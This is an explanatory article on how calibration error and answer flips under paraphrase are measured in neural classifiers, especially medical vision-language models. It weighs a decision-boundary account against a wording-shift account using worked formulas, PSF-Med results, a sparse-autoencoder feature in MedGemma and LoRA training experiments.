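# Calibration error and paraphrase sensitivity in neural classifiers, and whether they share a cause

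## How confidence, calibration and changed answers are measured

A neural classifier is a trained network that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of answers and attaches a probability to its choice, called its confidence. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right at that confidence. Paraphrase sensitivity is the model's tendency to change its answer when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. But for a yes/no question, the confidence and the answer both come from a single number inside the model, so the two failures may share a cause.

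In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model (VLM) from Google that answers text questions about images. Given a chest X-ray and the question "Is there pleural effusion?", which asks about fluid around the lungs, the model answered "Yes" with 99.98% confidence. When the question about the same image was reworded as "Is pleural fluid present?", it answered "No" with 65% confidence. One of the two answers must be wrong. The example comes from a collection of known answer changes, so it doesn't show how common they are.

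### From two scores to a confidence

MedGemma, like other language models, writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a score, the logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. Researchers turn such a model into a classifier by reading the logits at the position of the first answer token and keeping only those for "Yes" and "No". The margin is the difference between them:

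m = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

A positive margin means "Yes" and a negative one means "No". The usual conversion of logits into probabilities reduces, for two answers, to the sigmoid function of the margin, so the probability of "Yes" is

p = sigmoid(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it is never below one half. It depends only on the size of the margin, while the answer depends only on the margin's sign. In the effusion example, the margin is 8.75 for one wording and −0.625 for the other, which gives the two confidences above. The paraphrase shift, which is the change in the margin, is 9.375 logits. This is an extreme case. Sadanandan and Behzadan found an average shift of 1.63 across 158 yes/no questions about X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston hospital collection.

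The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero. An input here is the image and the question together, so rewording the question changes the input even when the image stays the same.

This reduction ignores whatever probability the model gives to other openings, such as "Possibly". The alternative is to let the model write its answer and then sort the text by keywords. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) did this in *PSF-Med* for a benchmark of reworded chest X-ray questions, and had to exclude between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses, depending on the model, because the text was ambiguous or off topic.

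Predictive entropy expresses the model's uncertainty on another scale. For two answers it is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, entropy peaks at 0.693 when p is one half and falls towards zero as the model becomes more certain. The confident "Yes" above has an entropy of about 0.0015 and the hesitant "No" about 0.647. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, point out that entropy with two answers always falls as the absolute margin rises, so both measures rank any list of items in the same order of certainty. High entropy at small margins therefore follows from the definitions and is not an empirical finding.

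With three or more answers, the gap between the two highest probabilities and the entropy are no longer equivalent measures. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 have no gap and an entropy of 0.78, while probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 have a gap of 0.10 but a higher entropy of 1.09. Studies with more than two answers must therefore state which quantity they use. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of language models on altered French inputs, defines margin as the gap between the two highest probabilities, whereas the yes/no studies use a gap between logits.

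### Calibration error, worked by hand

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of correct answers equals that confidence. Of 100 answers given at 80%, 80 should be right. Real confidences hardly ever repeat exactly, so in practice researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

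ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Here is an invented model that has answered 100 yes/no questions.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.67 | 20 | 0.55 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.67–0.83 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.83–1.00 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

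The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.09, or nine percentage points. All of it comes from overconfidence, meaning confidence above accuracy, but ECE does not record the direction because it takes absolute values. If the model had answered 27 of the 30 questions in the middle bin correctly, it would have been underconfident there by 0.15, and the ECE would have risen to 0.12. A signed version would have given 0.03 in that case, because the underconfidence would have partly offset the overconfidence elsewhere.

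ECE is an imprecise measure. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists seven weaknesses, two of which matter for the studies discussed later. Some bins may hold very few answers, which makes their accuracy unreliable. Measured ECE also tends to fall as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same, so figures from sets of different sizes are hard to compare. The entropy study by Sadanandan and Behzadan uses 15 bins on sets of 196 and 861 questions, so the smaller set averages about 13 questions per bin.

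The Brier score doesn't use bins. For yes/no questions, it is the average squared difference between p and the truth, where the truth is 1 if "Yes" is correct and 0 if "No" is. Lower is better. Lane explains that the score breaks down into a term for calibration, a term that rewards the model for separating likely cases from unlikely ones, and a term for how unpredictable the data are. A fall in the score may therefore reflect better separation with no gain in calibration.

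Temperature scaling, the simplest repair, divides every logit by one positive number T, which researchers fit on held-out data. A temperature of 2 would turn the effusion margins of 8.75 and −0.625 into 4.375 and −0.3125, and the confidences into 98.8% and 57.7%. Dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign of a margin, so both answers stay the same and still contradict each other. Platt scaling, an older method, fits two numbers, a and b, and computes sigmoid(a·m + b) from the margin m. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero. A nonzero b moves the decision boundary, which can change answers near it.

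### Being wrong, being unsure and being miscalibrated

In the invented table, the model is wrong most often in the lowest-confidence bin, where nine of 20 answers are errors. That bin adds nothing to the ECE because the model's average confidence there equals its accuracy, 55%. In the highest-confidence bin only a fifth of the answers are wrong, but that bin accounts for five sixths of the ECE.

A model that assigns 55% confidence to every answer and is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is low and it is wrong nearly half the time. Lane shows that a classifier can have an ECE of zero while ignoring its input. If 60% of the examples belong to one class, it only has to assign that class a probability of 60% every time. Conversely, a model can be accurate but poorly calibrated. If it answers 99 questions in 100 correctly and assigns 80% confidence each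 time, its confidence is 19 points too low.

The Brier score ranks these cases differently. The 55% model scores 0.2475. A model that always assigns 100% confidence and is right nine times in ten scores 0.10, which is much better, although its ECE is 0.10 and the first model's is zero. Which model is preferable depends on what the user needs, and researchers who report only one of the measures make that choice without discussing it.

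Inputs close to the decision boundary have low confidence by definition, and it is reasonable to expect more errors among them. Only a comparison of confidence with accuracy can show whether they also have more calibration error.

Calibration error is measured over a group of answers, whereas a change of answer under rewording can be observed on a single question. A single answer is either right or wrong, so any confidence between 0% and 100% will differ from the outcome, even if the model is well calibrated. Error on single questions is therefore not an adequate substitute for calibration error, and a study that relates calibration to changed answers has to group its questions, for instance by confidence or by model.

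### What counts as a flip

A question flips when the model changes its answer under at least one paraphrase, and the flip rate is the share of questions that flip. Sadanandan and Behzadan use these definitions in PSF-Med, which pairs 26,850 chest X-ray questions with 92,856 paraphrases. They compare the model's answer to each paraphrase with its answer to a designated original question.

If a question counts as flipped when at least one paraphrase changes the answer, the flip rate depends on how many paraphrases the researcher tries, because each extra paraphrase can add a flip but can't remove one. On MIMIC-CXR, MedGemma-4B flipped on 12.4% of questions with three paraphrases, 15.1% of those with four and 18.2% of those with five. The share of individual question-paraphrase pairs with different answers was 4.8%, and it stayed steady regardless of the number of paraphrases. When one of a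 question's four paraphrases changes the answer, the first measure counts the whole question as flipped, while the second counts one pair out of four. Two published flip rates are comparable only if they use the same measure and a similar number of paraphrases.

If every pair had an independent 4.8% chance of disagreeing, the flip rates in the three groups would be about 13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8%. The observed rates are lower, as we would expect if flips were concentrated in certain fragile questions rather than spread randomly across all of them. This evidence is weak because the three groups contain different questions, and it does not show what makes a question fragile.

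Flips also differ from errors. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording never flips. When a question has only two possible answers, a flip shows that one of the model's answers is wrong, but not which one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports separately how often a paraphrase turns a correct answer into an incorrect one and how often it does the opposite. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* counts only changes from correct to incorrect.

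All of this assumes that the reworded question is a real paraphrase. "Is pleural effusion present?" and "Can you rule out pleural effusion?" are worded similarly but have different correct answers. If the fluid is plainly there, the correct answer is "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second, so a model should change its answer rather than repeat "Yes". Researchers cannot simply reverse the expected answer for the second question, because a careful reader of a blurred image may see no effusion but still decline to rule one out, and so reasonably answer "No" to both.

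PSF-Med therefore keeps a rewording only if it would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. A language model, GPT-5-mini, applies the rule, and in a check on 500 pairs a model from another company agreed with it on 91.6%. Some doubtful pairs probably remain. As a precaution, Sadanandan and Behzadan's entropy study counts flips both on all 4,251 rewrites and on the 3,501 that preserve what they call the clinical operator, such as "is present" or "rule out".

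### Rewording for models that read no question

An ordinary image classifier has no text input to paraphrase, so researchers alter the picture in ways that leave its content intact, such as shifting it a pixel or two, adding faint noise or cropping it slightly differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test set called ImageNet-P from ten types of change. Each image becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames, for example by sliding sideways one pixel at a time. Their "flip probability" is the share of consecutive frame pairs for which the predicted class differs. For noise, where the frames have no natural order, they compare the prediction for each frame with the prediction for the clean image.

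This is a rate per step, so it is more comparable to the 4.8% above than to the 18.2%. Hendrycks and Dietterich use "Flip Rate" to mean something else, a network's flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, an early deep network. They define stability as the probability that the altered image gets the same class as the original, whether or not that class is correct. They chose not to compare predicted probabilities directly because models differ in calibration.

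The same method works for a vision-language model (VLM) if the question stays fixed. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) counts the answers that change when an image is blurred or its exposure, white balance or JPEG compression is adjusted. Blur is less clearly equivalent to a paraphrase than a one-pixel shift is, because it can remove detail the answer depends on.

Models that match images to text, such as OpenAI's CLIP, fall in between. The user supplies a list of class names, and the model returns the name that best fits the picture. Replacing "a photo of a sofa" with "a photo of a couch" is a paraphrase in the full sense, but it changes the decision boundary for every picture, whereas shifting an image moves only that image relative to a fixed boundary.

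Lane also reviews a proposal by Tao and colleagues to judge a model's confidence by the stability of its answers. A model with 90% confidence in an answer should keep that answer on 90% of slightly altered copies of the input. This allows a direct comparison between confidence and how often answers change, but a model could meet the standard and be wrong every time, so it cannot replace ordinary calibration.

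### How well a score predicts flips

To test whether low confidence goes with flips, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). With entropy as the score, this is the probability that a random question that flips has higher entropy than a random question that doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose two questions flip, with entropies of 0.65 and 0.30, and three do not, with entropies of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02. The flipped question has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of one flipped and one stable question, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

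Sadanandan and Behzadan advise reading the AUROC together with accuracy and the flip rate. They warn that a model that answers "Yes" to nearly everything will seldom flip, and that entropy may identify those few flips very well even though the model is clinically useless.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Temperature scaling multiplies all the margins by the same factor, so for a yes/no model it leaves the AUROC unchanged, while the ECE may change a great deal. Entropy can therefore predict flips equally well in a model with large calibration error and in one with almost none.

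## The case for a common cause in closeness to the decision boundary

According to the boundary account, paraphrase sensitivity and calibration error both arise from closeness to the decision boundary, where a slight shift changes the model's answer and its confidence is least reliable. Sadanandan and Behzadan made this claim in an April 2026 version of their entropy study. If this is true, answer flips and calibration error occur together because they share a cause, without either causing the other. The explanation of flips is mostly arithmetic, but the explanation of calibration error needs further assumptions.

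### How a shift becomes a flip

A paraphrase moves the margin from m to m + d, where d is the paraphrase shift. The answer flips when d has the opposite sign to m and a larger magnitude. An answer with a margin of 0.5 flips under any shift below −0.5, while an answer with a margin of 4 flips only under a shift below −4. Shifts between −4 and −0.5 therefore flip only the answer with the smaller margin.

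A similar rule holds with more than two answers. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, proved that altering a picture can change a classifier's answer only if the original margin is at most √2 times the length of the vector of logit changes. For example, the smallest change that can close a margin of 2 lowers the top logit by 1 and raises the runner-up's by 1. This change has length √2, and √2 times that length is 2, the original margin. The proof assumes nothing about the network. A small margin allows the answer to change but doesn't guarantee it, because the logits may also move apart.

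Numerical noise shows the effect of closeness to the decision boundary cleanly, because the input stays exactly the same. Processing several texts together slightly changes a language model's rounding errors. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compares 32,640 next-token choices by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, when it processes one text at a time and when it processes batches of 32. Batching changed 62 choices, and in each the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of all choices were that close, and about 96% of these stayed the same. Repeating the run without batching changed no choices.

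The largest disturbance in that experiment was 0.086 logits, but a paraphrase can move a margin by several logits, so we shouldn't expect such a sharp cut-off for paraphrases. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for changes in numerical precision: the chance that a token changes is roughly the chance that the margin is smaller than the typical change in a logit.

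### The chance of a flip

To turn this into a formula, suppose that paraphrase shifts follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A positive margin flips if d is below −m, which is the same as d/s being below −m/s. Negative margins behave symmetrically, so for either sign

P(one paraphrase flips the answer) = Φ(−|m|/s)

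A question avoids flipping under K paraphrases only if it survives each of them. If the shifts are independent, we can multiply the chances of survival:

P(at least one of K flips the answer) = 1 − (1 − Φ(−|m|/s))^K

With s = 1 and K = 5, this gives:

| Size of margin | Confidence | One paraphrase flips it | At least one of five flips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 31% | 84% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 58% |
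| 2 | 88% | 2.3% | 11% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.13% | 0.7% |

From the top row to the bottom, confidence rises by about half while the chance of a flip falls more than a hundredfold.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same expression for images. If a classifier has a flat boundary and we add normal noise with standard deviation σ to a picture, the error rate on the noisy copies is Φ(−distance/σ), where distance is measured from the clean picture to the boundary. If the classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong at σ = 0.1, the boundary is about 0.23 away. Most of the test pictures that Ford and colleagues tried came close to this relationship, even though neural networks don't have flat boundaries.

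The chance of a flip depends only on the ratio of margin to spread, and the spread s need not be near 1. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured a shift of 1.63 logits on MIMIC-CXR. If that is the average size of normally distributed shifts centred on zero, s is about 2. A question would then need a margin of 4, or 98% confidence, to have only an 11% chance of flipping on at least one of five paraphrases. Temperature scaling doesn't alter the ratio, so it would change only the confidence column.

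Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, assumed that the shifts around a question's average margin over rewordings, m, follow a logistic distribution instead of a normal one. If that distribution has centre zero and scale 1, the chance that a rewording gives the usual answer is sigmoid(|m|), which equals the classifier's confidence at m. A classifier with 90% confidence at m would give the same answer to nine rewordings in ten.

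Yang and colleagues tested the shape of the distribution on Mistral-7B, a language model, with science exam questions from ARC-Challenge, and found it approximately logistic. Their other results fit less well. ECE was 0.133 when they measured confidence by the share of rewordings that gave the same answer, and 0.252 when they took confidence from the logits. The two figures should have been close if the scale were 1. Accuracy also fell from 74% to 60% when they used the most common answer across rewordings, and shifts centred on the original margin would be unlikely to cause such a large drop. They suggest that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question.

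### What the formula assumes

Shifts from different paraphrases are unlikely to be independent. Five paraphrases that all replace a technical term with an everyday one may move the margin in much the same way. If all five shifts were identical, the chance of a flip at a margin of 0.5 would drop from 84% to 31%, the same as for a single paraphrase. If each pair of shifts had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 65% at a margin of 0.5, and about 8% instead of 11% at a margin of 2. Correlation could also explain why MedGemma's flip rate on MIMIC-CXR grew more slowly with extra paraphrases than independence would predict, so that pattern does not prove that some questions lie closer to the boundary than others.

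Shifts may also tend to go in one direction. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) put 500 questions from each of several datasets into 12 prompt templates with the same meaning. In nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in the logits than the question did. A template that lowers every margin by one logit flips each "Yes" with a margin between 0 and 1 but cannot flip any "No", however close it is to the boundary. The size of the margin then predicts flips poorly without its sign.

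The formula also uses a single s for all questions, but Liu and Chu's analysis gives a reason to think s varies. To a first approximation, the change in an answer's log-probability is at most the distance the rewording moves the model's internal representation, multiplied by how steeply the log-probability responds to such movement. Both factors can vary from question to question. The distance also depends on the kind of edit. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the representation most, followed by changes to spacing and punctuation, and then by synonyms.

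The predicted flip rate depends heavily on the assumption of a common s. MedGemma's confident "Yes" to the effusion question had a margin of 8.75, so with s = 2 a paraphrase would flip it about six times in a million. Either such flips are extremely rare, or some paraphrases cause much larger shifts than would be likely under a normal distribution with that spread.

The argument also requires that the shifts not grow with the margin. If s were always half the size of the margin, every question would have a 2.3% chance of flipping under each paraphrase, and the margin would not predict which questions flip. This could happen if a model's logits were on a larger scale for some topics than for others, because margins and shifts would then increase together.

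Finally, the formula measures closeness to the boundary by the margin in the output, which does not determine how far the input must move to reach the boundary. Suppose two questions both have a margin of 2. If the margin falls by one logit for each unit of change in the input, the boundary is two units away. If it falls by ten, the boundary is 0.2 units away. Kalita and Singh can translate their result into input distance only by assuming a limit L on how fast the logits change. A margin above √2·L·ε then rules out a flip from any input change of size ε or less. Experiments on image classifiers can show whether real margins follow input distance.

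### From errors to calibration error

Errors are also more common at small margins. In a well-calibrated model, the error rate is 38% at a margin of 0.5 and 5% at a margin of 3. If half of such a model's questions are at each of these margins, and we test every question with five independent paraphrases at s = 1, the model will be wrong on about 37% of the questions whose answers flip and 9% of the rest. Among questions with the same margin, however, flips and errors are unrelated.

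The calibration error in this example is zero. The questions that flip have an average confidence of 63% and an accuracy of 63%. Closeness to the boundary links flips to errors and to low confidence, but not to calibration error. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) likewise treats calibration and stability near the boundary as distinct statistical properties.

One way to extend the account is to treat the margin for a single wording as a noisy estimate of the question's average margin over all wordings. Suppose that the average is well calibrated and that s is 1. If a question's average margin is 0.5, the more likely answer is right 62% of the time. But the model's output depends on a single wording, which often moves the margin further from zero, on either side. Confidence on such questions therefore averages 69%, while accuracy is only 55%, because some wordings switch the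 model to the less likely answer. At an average margin of 3, confidence averages 93% and accuracy is 95%. The model would be overconfident by 14 points near the boundary and slightly underconfident far from it.

This version supplies what the boundary account requires, but the geometry does not guarantee that the average margin is well calibrated. It also makes the overconfidence hard to find, because the overconfidence would appear at higher confidences, where the shifts have moved questions that are really near the boundary. Among answers at 50% confidence, the model would be right about half the time.

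### Four predictions

The boundary account makes four predictions that experiments can test.

1. Questions that flip have smaller margins than questions that don't. For a yes/no model, this means that entropy should predict flips with an AUROC well above 0.5. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* reports a pattern of this kind: in all six language models, changes from correct to incorrect answers were most common in the quarter of questions with the smallest original margins. The test questions must not favour the prediction in advance. Sadanandan and Behzadan chose 200 flip-prone pairs for their fine-tuning study because the margins were near zero, so those pairs cannot serve as evidence here.

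2. Holding the margin fixed removes the link between flips and the other failure. Statisticians call this screening off. Kalita and Singh prove a version of it for errors: if the changes in the logits are unrelated to correctness once the original logits are known, flips add nothing to what those logits already reveal about errors. To test this, a researcher can compare flipping and stable questions with equal margins. If a single margin is only a noisy reading of the average, however, some link will remain until the researcher averages over several wordings.

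3. Questions that flip have a larger gap between confidence and accuracy, and not merely more errors. If a model is right on 65% of them and has an average confidence of 65%, the prediction fails, however many of its answers are wrong. If the average confidence is 80% and the gap is smaller for stable questions, the prediction holds.

4. Training that widens margins reduces both failures. The margins must widen relative to the shifts, and accuracy must keep pace with confidence. If training doubles a well-calibrated model's margins from 1 to 2 without improving its answers, flips become rarer, but confidence rises from 73% to 88% while accuracy stays at 73%.

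Two studies bear on the prediction about training. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy pictures, or on pictures deliberately altered to cause mistakes, increased the average distance to the boundary and helped the classifiers withstand more noise, but these results don't address calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training for consistent judgments across paraphrases also improved the calibration of guard models, which check chatbot responses for harmful content. But this training can shrink the shifts caused by paraphrasing as well as widen the margins, so the result doesn't establish that distance from the boundary was responsible.

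In the other direction, the same study reports that the rate of flips among uncertain answers fell from 50% to 3% after post-hoc calibration in ShieldGemma, a family of guard models from Google. If the calibration method is temperature scaling, it cannot change any answer, so the rate within a range of confidence can fall only because different answers now occupy that range. The drop would then be weaker support for a common cause than it appears.

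### One score for two failures

If the boundary account is right, a single threshold on the margin could partly replace separate checks for unstable answers and unreliable confidence, and a user would need to run the model only once. A hospital could accept answers with large margins and send the rest to a radiologist, without writing five paraphrases of every question and running the model six times. The confidence values might still need temperature scaling, because setting some answers aside does not correct the confidence values of those the hospital accepts.

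Kalita and Singh describe a way to choose such a threshold for flips without using labelled data or assuming a normal distribution. The user takes, say, 999 pictures, applies a fixed set of alterations to each and records √2 times the largest change in the logits. The 950th smallest of these values becomes the threshold. For a new picture from the same source, the chance that its margin exceeds the threshold and one of the alterations still flips the prediction is at most 5%. In principle, paraphrases could replace the alterations.

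The guarantee holds on average across images, and it may fail when new images come from a different source, such as another hospital. It also doesn't cover whether a stable answer is correct. If some paraphrases cause very large shifts, the user has to choose between a threshold so high that few answers pass and one that accepts confident answers that flip under paraphrase. MedGemma's "Yes" to the effusion question would pass almost any practical threshold.

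## The case that flips come from large shifts caused by wording

The wording account, a rival to the boundary account, holds that many flips happen because particular wordings move the margin a long way. A large enough shift can flip even a confident answer, as happened with MedGemma's "Yes" to the effusion question. Closeness to the boundary can't explain these flips, so the more of them there are, the weaker the case that calibration error and paraphrase sensitivity share a cause.

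In the formula for the chance of a flip, Φ(−|m|/s), the boundary account attributes flips mainly to differences in |m| and treats the spread s as roughly constant. In the wording account, s differs between questions and between types of rewording, so |m| alone is a poor guide. Suppose that 95% of rewordings produce shifts with s = 1 and the other 5% produce shifts with s = 8:

| Size of margin | Confidence | Chance that one rewording flips the answer | Share of those flips due to the s = 8 rewordings |
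|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| 2 | 88% | 4.2% | 48% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.5% | over 99% |

Without the rare rewordings that cause large shifts, an answer with a margin of 4 would flip in about three of every 100,000 rewordings. With them, it flips in about one of every 65. Almost all flips in confident answers therefore come from the wording, whereas answers with small margins flip mostly because so little change is needed.

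### Flip rates in PSF-Med

Most of the evidence for the wording account comes from chest X-rays. For the first version of PSF-Med, in February 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan had GPT-4 reword each question in three to five ways. They kept the rewordings that BioClinicalBERT, a language model trained on medical text, scored above 0.90 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. They also removed pairs in which one question asked whether a finding was present and the other asked whether it could be ruled out. The April version added the GPT-5-mini check described earlier. Their group, SAIL Lab at the University of New Haven, has since added a clinician audit of 1,200 pairs.

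The reported flip rates on MIMIC-CXR fell between the two versions, from 8.1–55.1% across six models in February to 3.3–36.8% across a larger set in April. The highest April rate is about eleven times the lowest, but the lowest belongs to a model that Sadanandan and Behzadan had trained for consistency. Without that model, the lowest rate is 6.7%, and the highest is about five and a half times that. It is also unclear what the April rates count, because the table's caption describes them as rates per paraphrase while the text defines a flip per question.

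Flip rates on MIMIC-CXR span a much narrower range, from 6.4% to 15.6%, on SAIL Lab's August 2026 leaderboard, which counts question-paraphrase pairs and covers only yes/no questions. RadFM, the radiology model with the 36.8% rate in April, has a rate of 13.7% on MIMIC-CXR in this leaderboard but 54.7% on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection. Newer general-purpose models also flip, with pooled rates from 5.7% for Kimi K3 to 11.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 500 hardest questions from each of three datasets.

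Differences in flip rate between models don't show why any of them flips. A model can have a low flip rate because its margins are wide, because its shifts are small or because it gives nearly every question the same answer. LLaVA-Rad, another radiology model, has a flip rate of 0.8% on PadChest, a Spanish collection, because it answers "Yes" to almost every question. SAIL Lab leaves a result out of a model's average if the model answered "Yes" to more than 98% of the original questions.

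### Which rewordings cause flips

Comparing types of rewording is more informative, because the original question and its margin stay the same. In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan found the highest flip rates, 25% to 35%, for what they call negation-adjacent rewordings, which change how a question frames the presence or absence of a finding (for example, "Is there X?" becomes "Can X be identified?"). Changes to sentence structure caused flips in 10% to 15% of cases, and word substitutions, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", in 6% to 8%. If margins are spread evenly near zero, the flip rate is roughly proportional to the typical shift, s, which would then be about four times as large for negation-adjacent rewordings as for word substitutions.

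These rates are strong evidence for the wording account only if all the rewordings were real paraphrases. The rates date from the first version, and the April version repeats them even though its new check rejected 93.3% of the negation-pattern paraphrases. If those rejections were right, many of the "flips" were answers to a different question, and the model may have been right to change its answer. This problem is less likely to affect the smaller difference between restructured sentences and word substitutions.

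Rewordings that change the text more are only slightly more likely to flip the answer. Pairs that flipped had an average similarity of 0.966, against 0.969 for pairs that didn't, and the correlation between textual distance and flips was only 0.09. Flips depend mainly on how a particular model responds to a particular wording.

Different models also flip on different questions. The average correlation between two models' flips was 0.07, so flips don't mainly come from X-rays or questions that are borderline for every model. This is evidence against a simple version of the boundary account in which some cases are inherently ambiguous, but it is compatible with the account itself, because a question can lie close to one model's decision boundary and far from another's.

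### A feature inside MedGemma that moves the margin

Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder to find out what changes inside MedGemma-4B when it flips. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Theirs has 16,384 features, about 70 of which are active on a given token, and comes from Gemma Scope 2, a set of autoencoders that Google trained on the general-purpose model underlying MedGemma. They applied it to 158 known flips at layer 17 of MedGemma's 34 layers.

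The activation of one feature, number 3818, often changed sharply between the two wordings. In the effusion example it rose from 0 to 268 as the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Across the 158 flips, the change in activation had a correlation of 0.71 with the change in the margin.

To test whether the feature moves the margin or only correlates with it, they subtracted the feature's change from the model's internal activity as it processed the reworded effusion question. The margin rose from −0.625 to 2.0, and the answer went back to "Yes". This recovered 28% of the original shift, compared with an average of 8% for ten other features. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because they chose features that had barely changed in this example, and undoing a tiny change should have little effect.

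In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan report applying the same intervention to all 158 flips. It recovered 45% of the shift on average and restored the original answer in 23 cases, but in 43 cases it recovered less than a quarter of the shift. On 158 pairs that had not flipped, it moved the margin by only 0.03 logits on average.

The intervention undid more than half of the shift in 62 cases but restored the answer in only 23. In at least 39 cases, therefore, the shift was more than twice the size of the original margin. For example, if a rewording moves the margin from 1 to −3, undoing 60% of the shift only brings it back to −0.6, and the answer is still "No". This fits the wording account, but the original margins may also have been small, and a set that contains only flips will overrepresent both large shifts and small margins.

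Sadanandan and Behzadan also ran a broader test that didn't depend on choosing flips in advance. When they set the feature to zero for every question, MedGemma's flip rate on MIMIC-CXR fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and its accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Zeroing another feature of similar typical strength left the flip rate almost unchanged, at 15.4%. On PadChest, zeroing the original feature reduced the flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8%. The feature therefore seems to cause some flips, but most remain without it. The reduction was largest for negation-adjacent rewordings, the type that the later check mostly rejected.

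What the feature represents is less clear. PSF-Med describes it as a response to formal clinical language and reports activations of 0 to 50 for the casual "Does this show X?". The follow-up study reports 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and zero for questions about ruling pneumothorax out, and concludes that the feature distinguishes questions about presence from questions about exclusion. Neither description explains the effusion example, where both wordings ask about presence in similar language. In another pair, the activation was zero for "Is there evidence of pulmonary nodules?" and 185 for "Can you see any lumps in the lungs?", the opposite of what the formality explanation predicts.

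### Training models to ignore wording

If large shifts cause flips, training that shrinks the shifts should also reduce flips. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that researchers train while the rest of the model stays frozen. They put it in layers 15 to 19 of MedGemma-4B and trained it on 500 pairs of wordings. They first rewarded only matching answers, and the model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, so they added a second term to the training objective to reward correct answers.

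On 158 MIMIC-CXR questions, this adapter reduced flips from 14.6% to 4.4% and the average shift from 1.63 to 0.33 logits. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference well within chance. The adapter also worked on PadChest, which it had not seen in training. On a set of 250 questions with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, the average shift fell from 1.08 to 0.35, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. (Since 7.8% of 250 is 19.5 questions, that figure may be an average over several runs.)

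The shifts on PadChest shrank by 68%, but flips fell by only 43%. If every shift had shrunk by the same proportion while the margins were unchanged and evenly spread near zero, the flip rate would have fallen to about 4.4%. Either the margins shrank as well or some large shifts remained after training, and we can't tell which from the published averages.

The adapter's success is not evidence that feature 3818 causes the problem. In a separate comparison, an adapter in layers 0 to 10 reduced the average shift from 1.87 to 0.26 logits, whereas one in layers 15 to 19, around the feature, reduced it only to 0.38. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that early changes stop the sensitivity to wording from developing.

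A more direct experiment changes only the wording a model sees in training. The model card for FlipLens, a small chest X-ray model from Sadanandan's doctoral work that AlphaNeural hosts, describes training the same design in three ways, with eight runs of each:

| Wording in training | Flip rate | Flip rate on wordings withheld from training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every paraphrase | 4.8% | 26.6% | 75.3% |
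| One fixed wording | 67.1% | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Wording style linked to the answer | 88.4% | 87.4% | 58.1% |

The withheld wordings come from separate runs trained on half of the paraphrases. In the third condition, the style of the question indicated the correct answer during training, so the model could learn to rely on style. The data contained equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers for each finding, so the models could not gain anything by favoring one answer.

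This is the best evidence here that wording itself can cause most of a model's flips. The increase doesn't seem to depend on where the decision boundary lies, since the three conditions kept the same order when Sadanandan moved the boundary to 17 positions. A measure of spread that doesn't depend on the boundary's position also rose, from 0.023 to 0.498 and then 1.362. However, accuracy fell along with consistency, so margins may have shrunk while shifts grew, and moving the boundary doesn't rule that out.

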